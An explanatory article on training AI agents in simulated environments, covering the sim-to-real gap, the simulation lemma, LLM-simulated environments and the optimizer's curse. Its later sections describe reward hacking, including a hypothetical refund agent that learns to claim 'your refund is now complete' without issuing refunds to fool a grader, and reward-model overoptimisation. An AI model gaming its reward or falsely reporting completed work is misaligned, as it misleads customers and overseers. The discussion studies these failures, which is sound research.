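# Training AI systems in simulation: why it falls short on open-ended tasks and where it works

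## What a simulated training loop is

Training in simulation means having an AI system practise in a simulator, which stands in for the environment where the system will later work. The simulator can be a program that holds the rules of chess, a physics engine for a robot arm, a language model that writes the replies of an imaginary customer, or a file of old records that a program plays back. The system attempts a task in the simulator, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and a learning algorithm changes the system to make behaviour like its highest-scoring attempts more likely. A simulated training loop repeats this cycle without taking in new data from the real environment.

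The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its own actions instead of from worked examples. Most of this learning happens in simulators because real data are scarce and bad actions in the real world can do unbearable damage, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025). Developers of language models have adopted the technique on a large scale. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and they describe a market in practice environments such as imitation Airbnb sites and spreadsheets. A plain copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of the messaging program Slack at around $300,000.

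### The parts of the loop

An online shop might want a language model to handle refund requests. The model could write to the customer, look up an order, send money back or swap an item, and it would have to follow the company's rules on returns. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a similar mock shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders to test such agents. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes training a small language model on cancellations, exchanges and returns in a later version of that shop.

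The loop begins with a task source, which uses the product catalogue, the company's rules and someone's assumptions about what customers ask for to produce a task. Each task consists of a starting state of the order database and a reason for a customer to write in. In one τ-bench task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more. Her instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

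The environment receives one action at a time (a message to the customer or a call to a tool) and returns an observation (the customer's reply or the tool's output). It also updates an underlying state that the agent never sees in full. In τ-bench, ordinary Python functions change the order database, while a language model writes Davis's messages. According to the overview in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), simulated customers in benchmarks like this one usually know the full task from the start.

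When the conversation ends, the loop scores the agent's behaviour with a number called the reward. Yao and colleagues calculate it by multiplying two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The final database must be identical to the one outcome they marked as correct, and the agent's messages must contain the required facts. In Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, leave the furniture alone and quote both possible savings, 54.04 and 41.64. They concede that an episode with a reward of 1 may still not be good, because the agent can break the shop's rules by issuing the return without asking Davis to confirm it and still produce the correct database.

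Last comes the update, which takes in the scored attempts and puts out a changed model. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation, one of several that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of the attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Suppose the refund agent tries Davis's case eight times and succeeds twice. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the algorithm makes the choices in the two successes more likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero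 and the model learns nothing from the case. This is why several people Barber and Denain questioned wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

The update changes the policy, the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. (Yao and colleagues also use "policy" for the shop's written rules, which are a different thing.) The expected score of a policy p, written J(p), is the total reward it would collect on average over many episodes, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. With a single 0-or-1 reward at the end and no such discount, J(p) is the share of cases that the refund agent gets right.

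This loop doesn't require a real customer, because a program can generate the tasks, the environment's responses, the grades, or all three. Practice on such material is synthetic rehearsal. *EnvACE* (2026) uses "rehearsal" in a related sense, for a model that practises producing the environment's responses itself. In continual learning, the word instead means replaying old training data so that a model does not forget it.

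### Why people simulate

A shop could let the refund agent learn on live customers, but it would pay for every wrong refund, and the agent would insult some customers. Li, Jin and colleagues write that cost, safety and privacy often make such direct learning infeasible, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes practice before any contact with real users as a critical use of simulated users. Robots learn to walk in simulation for the same reason, since a simulated fall breaks nothing.

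Speed matters as much. In the blog post *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) notes that collecting data in a clinical trial easily takes months, and that even on a website a new policy often needs approval. Reinforcement learning is also fragile. Jiang says students who apply standard algorithms to a new problem commonly need weeks or months to get anything working, even with a fast simulator.

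A simulation is also repeatable, which the update rule above requires because it compares attempts that start from the same point. A real shop could not have Davis come in eight times with the same order and in the same mood. Yao and colleagues used this repeatability to measure consistency. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61 per cent of their retail tasks on a single try, but the chance that it solved a task on all eight tries was only about 25 per cent. A shop that saw each customer only once would have had trouble measuring this inconsistency.

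### Four kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in what computes the next state, and so in where errors can enter. The simplest case is a simulator that implements the task's exact rules. A chess program uses the same rules as the real game, so a win in the program is a real win. The refund agent's simulator can be exact in part. If the mock shop runs the same database code as the real one, that part is exact, though the simulated customers may not be.

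Robot simulators usually rely on engineered physics. People write down equations of motion and measure the masses and friction that go into them, so errors come from the simplifications and the measurements. Da and colleagues note that these simulators typically assume an action takes effect at once, whereas real mechanical parts respond with a delay. Hand-built copies of software are similar. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people who build website clones end up with a buggy site that is useless for training.

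A learned model, or world model, replaces the hand-written program with a network trained on data to predict what follows an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to build one for agents that work in text. A language model can generate each next state, such as a web page or customer reply, or it can write code once that then acts as the environment. Code is easier to check and gives the same result each time, but free text covers far more situations. Free text is harder to check because there is rarely one correct next state to compare it with.

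According to *CM2* (2026), having a language model simulate the whole environment has become the dominant approach in training for tool use, because real software interfaces are expensive to maintain. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of the tools, a sample conversation and the history so far, and had it make up the rest. When an agent looked up a passenger who had no record, the simulator produced a birth date, a street address and a credit card. The simulator also assigned the reward of 0 or 1. An 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 23.8 per cent on airline and retail service tasks reached 49.3 per cent after training on generated conversations, and 51.0 per cent after reinforcement learning in the simulated environment.

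These are large gains, though most of them came before the reinforcement learning started. The test was τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which another language model plays the customer, so the result shows transfer from one simulator to another. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that seven leading models were markedly worse at simulating actions that change the state of an environment than actions that leave it unchanged. This weakness affects refunds because paying money back changes the state, while looking up an order does not.

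Finally, replayed history uses records of what actually happened, such as last year's refund conversations or ten years of share prices. The records can't react to what the agent does. If a human clerk offered Davis an exchange and the agent offers a refund, the records don't show how Davis would have replied. A common workaround is to score the agent on whether it picks the same action as the clerk.

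### The sim-to-real gap

The difference between practice and work has a standard measure, the sim-to-real gap:

G(p) = J_sim(p) − J_real(p)

J_sim(p) is the expected score of policy p in the simulator, and J_real(p) is its expected score in the real environment. An agent that settles 90 per cent of simulated refund cases and 70 per cent of real ones has a gap of 0.20 between the two scores. Da and colleagues define this gap for any performance measure, but require the same measure in both environments. This is difficult for the refund agent because only the mock shop has an answer key.

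The gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. If it were 0.20 for every policy, the loop would still pick the best one, since subtracting a constant does not change which score is highest. If the gap varies between policies, the loop can pick a worse one. Suppose a second agent settles 85 per cent of simulated cases and 80 per cent of real ones. The loop discards it in favour of the first agent, which scores higher in simulation but settles fewer real cases.

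Where does the gap come from? Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a scheme from robotics and look for mismatches in four places. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, that others build on.)

- *Observations*: what the agent sees. Real customers make typing errors, leave things out and write in other languages.
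- *Actions*: what the agent can do. A tidy list of distinct tools becomes a cluttered one, with near-duplicates and slow responses.
- *Transitions*: what happens next. In the mock shop a refund call succeeds at once, while the real payment service sometimes times out or does half the job.
- *Rewards*: what counts as good. The simulator checks whether the answer was right, and the business also pays for delay and for each use of a tool.

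They do not split G into four numbers that sum to it, and one mismatch can cause another, as when a delayed action changes the reward that follows. Their most concrete evidence concerns observations. When the instructions switched from English to Chinese, GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models tended to choose the right tool but fill in its fields in Chinese, where the software expected English.

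*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, tried to measure the effect of each mismatch. It disturbed 199 single-turn tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each traced to a reported software fault or a published study. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 points for disturbed observations, 10 to 20 for actions, about 30 for transitions and about 40 for rewards. The ordering is informative, but the numbers need careful interpretation. The observation tests covered typing errors and rewording but no change of language, which probably explains why their effect was so small compared with the Chinese results. The transition tests made the first tool call fail every time, far more often than it would with a working service. The reward tests changed the names and advertised costs of tools, so they measure how easily a misleading label draws a model to the wrong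 tool more than the effect of a difference between two ways of scoring.

### Two jobs for a simulator

Jiang's post arose from a misunderstanding with a collaborator. Jiang had suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and the collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would itself be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near-exact replica for training the policy that will run the real network. Jiang wanted a "vibe simulator", a crude sandbox for testing whether the data collection, the learning algorithm and the final evaluation work together. Researchers then discard the policy trained in the sandbox, keep the debugged pipeline and run it on real data.

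A digital twin is useful because it avoids real-world limits, allowing millions of trial conversations where the shop could allow none. But a vibe simulator has to reproduce those limits, so if the shop will only ever have a fixed file of old conversations to learn from, the test run must learn from a fixed file too. A pipeline that succeeds in simulation may still fail in the real system, but failure in simulation can rule out a pipeline that could not have worked.

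Jiang thinks that many disputes arise because people don't say what job the simulator is meant to do. His example is Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the hard video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by resetting the game to positions it had already reached. Some researchers called that cheating. Jiang argues that resets are legitimate if the eventual application has an accurate simulator to train in, and invalid if the learning must happen in a real system that can't be reset. Arguments about the refund agent can go wrong in the same way. An engineer who reports that simulated customers exposed a bug in the reward code and a critic who doubts that they resemble people closely enough to train on can both be right. A simulated training loop always uses its simulator as a digital twin, even if the simulator isn't accurate enough to be one, because the policy trained in it is the one that gets deployed.

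### What makes a task open-ended

How much fidelity a loop needs depends on the task. A task is open-ended if nobody can list in advance all its possible situations, acceptable solutions or success criteria. In practice, open-ended tasks have three properties. First, situations arise that no designer specified, such as a customer who wants to cancel an order placed by a relative who has since died. Second, the environment reacts, so customers who discover which stories win a refund start telling them. Third, success is hard to check, because a refund decision can follow every rule and still lose the customer, or satisfy a customer who is committing fraud.

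The rubric in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly counts a task's goal as complex when the standards are subjective, when several approaches are valid or when no one can define the end state beforehand. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rated its own software tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novel situations and coordination in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and each extra point was associated with a fall of roughly 8 per cent in success, though models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidy ones. Because no task scored above 8, these results are weak evidence about tasks that are open-ended in all three respects.

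Researchers do evaluate systems on such tasks, mostly by hand. The evaluations collected in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) give an agent a long, difficult job in the real world and study its behaviour in detail, at costs ranging from under 100 dollars to tens of thousands. A training loop has to grade many thousands of attempts, so its designers are under pressure to make the task checkable first. In the shop tasks that Yao and colleagues call open-ended, the conversations vary freely, but the researchers rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final database could be correct. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times to catch the remaining ambiguities.

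## How small simulator errors grow over a long task

A simulator can get almost every step right and still give a badly wrong score for a whole task, because each step starts from the state that the previous step produced. If the mock shop records a refund against the wrong order in the third turn, every later lookup of that order is wrong too. This happens even with one fixed policy and no learning at all. (A training loop adds to the trouble by favouring policies that profit from the errors.)

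### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how far such errors can spread. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The lemma converts two errors in a single step into a limit on the sim-to-real gap over the whole task.

The reward error, e_R, is the largest difference between the simulated and the real reward for any action in any state. The transition error, e_P, is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and the real probabilities of what happens next, again for any action in any state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real environment. If the real payment service times out on 1 per cent of refund calls, and the simulated service never times out but is otherwise identical, the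 distance for that action is 0.01.

Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and R_max, and that a discount factor g, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts g^t times its face value. No policy can then score more than R_max/(1 − g), and 1/(1 − g) acts as the effective length of the task in steps. For any fixed policy p, the lemma gives:

|J_sim(p) − J_real(p)| ≤ e_R/(1 − g) + g × e_P × R_max/(1 − g)²

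The proof compares the two environments one step at a time. Let V(s) be the score that p can expect in the real environment from state s onwards, let V_sim(s) be the same in the simulator, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. Each value equals the next reward plus g times the value of the state that follows, so only three things can push the two values apart:

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most e_R.
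2. The next states have different probabilities. V always lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − g), so moving a share e_P of the probability from one set of states to another changes the average of V by at most e_P × R_max/(1 − g). Discounting multiplies this by g.
3. Even from the same next state, the two environments give values that differ by up to D, which discounting turns into g × D.

Adding these gives D ≤ e_R + g × e_P × R_max/(1 − g) + g × D. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the same argument in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, but they use a looser bound at the second step, which doubles their transition term.

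With g = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the best possible score is 100. A reward error of 0.001 can shift the score by at most 0.1. A transition error of 0.001 can shift it by up to 9.9, and a transition error of 0.01 by up to 99, a limit that is almost useless because the score must lie between 0 and 100 anyway. Transition errors have a much larger effect because they can occur at any of roughly 100 steps, and each one can affect roughly 100 steps after it.

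Errors grow more slowly in tasks like refund cases, which have a limited number of steps and a single reward at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the transition error is at most e per step, the simulated and real probabilities of the states after H steps differ by at most H × e, or by 1 if that is smaller. When the final reward lies between 0 and 1, this is also the most that transition errors can add to the gap between simulated and real reward, on top of any grading error. Transition errors of 0.01 per step could therefore make a simulated refund conversation of 20 steps misstate the success rate by up to 20 percentage points. At 100 steps the limit reaches 1, so it no longer constrains the error.

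### A worst case and not a forecast

In practice, a simulator's errors rarely all bias the score in the same direction. Simulated customers who accept an exchange too readily raise the refund agent's score, and those who lose patience too early lower it, so the two errors may partly cancel. Other errors have no effect, such as a wrong entry in a field that nobody reads again.

The classic formula also overstates the worst case. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a bound that is tight down to its constants and grows less than proportionally with the transition error. Suppose a real service earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever, while its simulated copy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of crashing for good. With g = 0.99, the real service is worth 100 and the simulated one about 50, so the gap is about 50. No simulator with correct rewards and a transition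 error of 0.01 can do worse, because once a run has gone wrong, a second error adds no further loss. The classic limit of 99 counts some of the same losses twice. With an error of 0.001, the gap in this example is 9.0, close to the classic 9.9, so the correction matters mostly for poor simulators.

Another weakness of the limit is that e_P is the largest error anywhere. If the simulator is very wrong about one state, the limit is useless, even if the policy never goes near that state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the simulator's average error on its training data, plus a penalty for how far the policy's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced those data. This version is probably more useful for a learned simulator, which may be accurate only in situations similar to its training data.

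### Language models that play the environment

*EnvSimBench*, which found that models struggle with actions that change the state, comes close to measuring how large the error is at each step when a language model simulates the environment. An agent was run in 191 tool environments written as ordinary programs, and 400 single steps were selected from 167 of them. For each step, the model under test receives the complete state before the action, the agent's tool call and the tool's program code. It must produce the message the agent would see and a list of changes to the state. Running the real program supplies both correct answers, so no language model has to judge another. The model scores one point if the message is exactly right and a separate point if the state is exactly right.

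When the action changed nothing, the seven models left the state unchanged in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. When one item had to change, they got the new state right in 36 to 72 per cent, depending on the model. When five had to change, no model got it right in more than 4 per cent. A refund can easily require five changes: the order's status, the customer's balance, the stock count, a log entry and a timestamp.

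Accuracy rose again to between 4 and 28 per cent on steps with seven to twelve changes, mostly on actions that repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. A larger set of 1,300 steps gave similar results, with 53 to 81 per cent right at one change and 1 to 6 per cent at five. Letting the models reason at length before answering helped little, raising accuracy across all state-changing steps in the original set from 10 to 23 per cent to 19 to 25 per cent. Newer models may do better.

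Some of the mistakes were ones a person might make. In one case, the agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four models rejected them for false reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three models rejected ordinary latitudes such as 38.75. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that a task was already complete when the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. Many task managers refuse to complete a task twice, and the model seems to have followed that expectation instead of the state it was given.

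The models often gave the correct message even when they got the state wrong. When four of the models made errors on steps with three or more changes, the message was still exactly right at least half the time. A refund agent would read "refund issued" and continue, with nothing in the conversation to show that the simulated order still counted as unpaid or unreturned.

The scoring is strict and in one respect unfair, because it requires an exact match even for timestamps and record numbers that depend on when the program runs, which no model could predict. For the six models with published counts, such fields occur in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on steps with three or more changes. But even if all the failures with such fields counted as successes, each of the six models would still get more than half of these steps wrong.

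### How simulated responses drift

*EnvSimBench* gives the model the true state at every step, so an error in one step cannot carry over to another. A simulator in a training loop often has to work out the current state from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so any mistakes in those replies become part of the evidence for its next answer. If the simulated shop confirms a return without recording it, the only trace is a sentence in the transcript. Twenty messages later, the model may overlook that sentence and offer the same return again.

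Errors grow faster when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. A simulator learns from recorded runs in which people or earlier agents mostly did sensible things. When a new agent tries something odd, such as asking to exchange an item halfway through its return, the simulator has few similar examples and predicts whatever usually happens. The result may be a state that could not exist in the real shop, which makes the next prediction even less reliable. The error per step, e, is fixed in the formulas, but here it rises as the run gets further from the recorded data.

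Errors still accumulate over a long task when a simulator is highly accurate at each step. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues report about 99 per cent single-step accuracy for simulators of ALFWorld and SciWorld, two text games about household chores and school science. These games have short, orderly states, and the surveyed simulators learn from tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment, which probably explains much of the contrast with the results above. Even so, if each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, only about 61 per cent of fifty-step runs would be error-free, compared with about 90 per cent of ten-step runs.

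There is less direct evidence on drift. Chen and colleagues removed the earlier turns from their simulator's prompt, had GPT-4o grade the runs the simulator generated, and found a marked loss of consistency, with the simulated pages often going off topic. The survey of text world models also describes an experiment on web agents in which short descriptions of what had changed were about as useful as full pages for looking a few steps ahead. The short descriptions lost their value fastest when the agent planned further ahead.

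### Agents that trained in simulation and did well

With error rates like these, training inside a language model might seem hopeless. Two sets of experiments suggest otherwise.

Chen and colleagues built DreamGym, which trains an 8-billion-parameter language model to act as the environment. The model writes out reasoning about the agent's action before giving the next state and the reward, and it can use the task, the conversation so far and similar past experiences. The states are simplified, which leaves fewer details to get wrong. For a shopping site, the model produces a list of products and buttons instead of the page's full code. The researchers think agents can practice in an environment that isn't perfectly realistic, as long as the experience is varied, informative and correct about cause and effect.

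They tested agents on three benchmarks: WebShop, a mock online shop with 1.18 million products; ALFWorld; and WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a forum and a shop. Some agents practised in the benchmark's original environment and others only in DreamGym, but all took the final test in the original environment. The table averages the results over three small language models, all trained with group relative policy optimisation.

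| Success rate (%) | 80,000 original steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 original steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| ALFWorld | 72.0 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe simulated practice as on par with practice in the original environments on WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop but somewhat generous for ALFWorld, where simulated practice scored 2 to 9 points lower in all six comparisons (three models, two learning algorithms). The results in the right-hand column are more impressive. On WebShop, simulated practice followed by a short period in the original environment beat training only in the original environment with sixteen times as much practice there.

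The WebArena-Lite result needs more caution. The paper's discussion cites success rates above 30 per cent, but its results range from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent for agents trained purely in DreamGym. The relative improvement over other methods does exceed 30 per cent, though that amounts to roughly 4 to 13 more tasks out of 165 than training in the original environment. The original environment also worked poorly for training. The researchers could run only four servers and had to reset them by hand. Some runs failed to execute, and the built-in grader misjudged certain tasks. Training in DreamGym may have produced better results partly because it avoided these faults.

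Although the agents practised only on simulated steps, DreamGym's simulator needed data from the original environments. It learned from 3,600 recorded runs of WebShop, 5,200 of ALFWorld and 4,800 of WebArena. At about ten steps per run, that is tens of thousands of steps from each. The recordings are reusable, and the researchers found that fewer would suffice, since WebShop agents still had a success rate above 50 per cent with 10,000 recorded steps.

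The DreamGym paper also uses the simulation lemma to argue that gains in simulation must carry over to the real environment. The real improvement is at least the simulated improvement minus twice the lemma's limit, because the limit applies once to the old policy and once to the new. In the earlier example with a transition error of 0.001, this subtracts 19.8 points out of 100. The paper says a simulator can keep its reward and transition errors very small in practice, but it estimates neither. Its direct check on quality was to have GPT-4o score 100 runs from 0 to 2 for consistency and similar traits. The test results are much better evidence for DreamGym than this guarantee is.

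In the second set of experiments, practice in simulation worked better than practice in the real software. Li and colleagues, whose simulator invented the passenger record in the airline example, also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They first trained it on 30,000 examples that other language models had written, starting from 76 solved tasks. The model then practised tasks that need one application, either in the benchmark's own software or in an imitation run by OpenAI's o4-mini, and was tested on tasks that need two or three. After practising in the imitation, it solved 64.7 per cent of the two-application tasks and 34.5 per cent of the three-application tasks, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 per cent after practising in the real software.

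The researchers credit richer feedback, because the original software returns a short fixed error message, whereas o4-mini would explain, for example, that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A simulator can therefore be better for training than the original software even when it is not fully faithful to it. But o4-mini is also far better at office tasks than the model being trained, averaging 78.6 per cent on the same test tasks against that model's 42.6 per cent before the simulated practice. Some of the gain may come from o4-mini's knowledge of the job, passed on through its error messages and grading. Judging by the percentages, each test set probably had only 50 to 55 tasks, which would make the lead two or three tasks per set. A lead that small shows that imitation software can work about as well as the original here, but not that it is better.

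All of these final tests were benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated shop, ALFWorld is a game, and OfficeBench is a fixed set of office exercises, so the "real" side of each comparison was a program that researchers could run and reset. The DreamGym runs were also short, and its simulator was trained on recordings of the same environments used for the test. When Chen and colleagues transferred agents between environments, practice on WebShop helped on WebArena and vice versa, but agents that moved from websites to household chores did much worse.

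These successes are compatible with the very low scores for simulating state changes. A simulated change counts as correct only if every field of the database is right, while training mainly needs good attempts to receive higher rewards than bad ones on average. A language model can often simulate short tasks in familiar settings well enough for that. The experiments don't show how long or unfamiliar a task can get before the simulation is no longer good enough.

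### Shorter runs and real databases

One remedy for errors that grow with the number of simulated steps is to simulate fewer steps. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues proposed an early and influential version for simulated robots, called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The agent acts in its actual environment and stores the states it visits. A learned model then starts from a stored state, predicts a few steps ahead and stops before the errors build up. With an error of 0.01 per step, the predicted state probabilities can be off by at most 0.05 after five steps and 0.20 after twenty.

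The refund agent could practise this way by starting from the middle of a recorded conversation and continuing it for two or three turns. But the reward usually arrives later, so the training loop needs a separate estimate of how well the unfinished conversation will turn out, and that estimate can also be wrong. MBPO also keeps collecting new states from the real environment, which a purely simulated training loop does not do.

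Another remedy is to keep records in a database instead of relying on the language model to track them. Agent World Model (AWM), a 2026 system, generates environments as program code backed by a database, and every tool call reads or changes that database. A refund that affects five fields updates all five, and the shop's record is still correct fifty steps later.

Some designs combine a language model with a program. The model can predict only what an action changes, and the program can apply that change to a stored copy of the state, so that everything else stays as it was. *EnvSimBench* describes a specialised simulator trained to work this way. With only 4 billion parameters, it got 45.3 per cent of the resulting states right, slightly more than the 42.3 per cent achieved by the best of the seven large models, but with five simultaneous changes it got only 2 per cent right.

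A database keeps a record of what has happened in the simulated shop, but it doesn't ensure that the rules in the code match the real shop's. If the generated code allows returns for 60 days and the company allows 30, the simulator will apply the wrong limit every time.

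## How optimisation finds the simulator's mistakes

If a simulated shop allows returns for 60 days when the real limit is 30, any refund agent that accepts late returns will score too high. When engineers only want to measure how well one existing agent will do, the mistake might add a few points to their estimate. But training keeps whatever scores highest, so a version that accepts every late return has an advantage. This is called simulator exploitation, which means gaining score through behaviour that works only because the simulator or its scoring is wrong.

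Part of the problem appears even earlier, when the simulator is right on average and no agent exploits anything.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

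The same thing happens when engineers choose between versions of the refund agent. Each version's observed score is its true score plus an error. Suppose there are 100 versions, whose true success rates follow a normal distribution around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each version attempts 100 simulated cases, and with so few cases, luck alone adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The winner's expected score then follows in three steps:

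1. The variances add up to 9 + 25 = 34, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √34, or about 5.83 points.
2. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 2.51 × 5.83 = 14.6 points better than average.
3. True differences account for only 9/34 of the variance, so on average only 9/34 of any observed lead is real. The winner is really about 3.9 points better than average.

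The engineers would expect the winning agent to settle nearly 65 per cent of cases, but it would actually settle about 54 per cent. They would also usually have picked the wrong version, since the best of the 100 is about 7.5 points above average.

| Versions compared | Winner's apparent lead (points) | Winner's real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 5.0 |

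Searching more widely does help here, since the real lead keeps growing. But the exaggeration grows too, from about 7 points with 10 versions to about 14 with 1,000. (Investors who try many trading strategies on the same past prices have the same problem.)

The curse is weaker when the options really do differ a lot, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), after finding that an error in their simulation model had made some of their original figures wrong.

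A partial remedy is to discount the scores. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such a method estimates how much of the spread between options is error and pulls each score towards the average accordingly. In the example, it would multiply every lead by 9/34. This gives a sensible forecast for the winner but doesn't change which version wins, because every version has the same amount of error. If the errors differ, the ranking can change. A lead of 12 points with an error of 5 shrinks to 3.2, while a lead of 9 points with an error of 2 shrinks to 6.2.

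### Errors that more runs cannot remove

So far the error has come from luck, and simulation is good at reducing this kind of error. If each version attempts 10,000 cases instead of 100, the error falls from 5 points to 0.5. The winner then looks about 7.6 points better than average and is actually about 7.4 points better.

Systematic error is different because it comes from the simulator and repeats in every run. Suppose simulated customers accept exchanges more readily than real ones and lose patience with long messages sooner. The simulator then overrates versions that often offer exchanges and underrates those that write long messages. Even if these errors average zero across the 100 versions, a standard deviation of 5 points means the winner will again look 14.6 points better than average but be only 3.9 points better. Running 10,000 or even a million cases per version changes neither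 number.

The sim-to-real gap varies between policies, which can make an optimisation loop choose the worse of two agents. An engineer who repeats the test ten times and gets the same high score has ruled out luck, but not systematic error in the simulator. To reduce that error, someone has to improve the simulator or test the agent in the real shop.

### From choosing to training

In the example, all 100 versions existed before anyone scored them. Training produces new versions as it goes, and each update starts from behaviour that scored well in the last round, so something the system first did by a rare accident can become its regular behaviour.

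A language model that grades the refund conversations might wrongly record a success whenever the agent writes "your refund is now complete". If the agent at first writes this without issuing a refund in 1 per cent of its attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such case, and a batch of 500 has a more than 99 per cent chance. Each of those attempts gets full marks, so the update makes the phrase more common. After enough rounds the agent may write it in nearly every conversation, and then it gains nothing by issuing refunds.

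High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's mistakes. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly, as Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Errors outside the simulator's training data may do no harm until a policy starts to exploit them.

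### Why the real score can fall

In the table above, a wider search always improved the real score, but by less than it improved the simulated score. But training against an imperfect simulator can make the real score peak and then fall while the simulated score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It replaces the human judge during training, so it is the scoring half of a simulator. Using real people would have required too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised language models against these smaller ones, and used the gold model to measure how answer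 quality had changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. For each method they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain R in gold score closely followed these formulas:

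Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The small model's own score does not fall in this way. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

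Gao and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true quality and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The fall in quality, which did not occur in the table, must therefore come from another kind of error. They think the main cause is that the reward model becomes less reliable as answers move away from its training data. In their example, longer answers in the training data are usually better, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then makes answers much longer than is useful.

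Larger reward models and more training data made over-optimisation less severe. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its performance peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. These models were all from the GPT-3 generation and, according to the paper, weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. The paper's formulas might not hold for systems that are.

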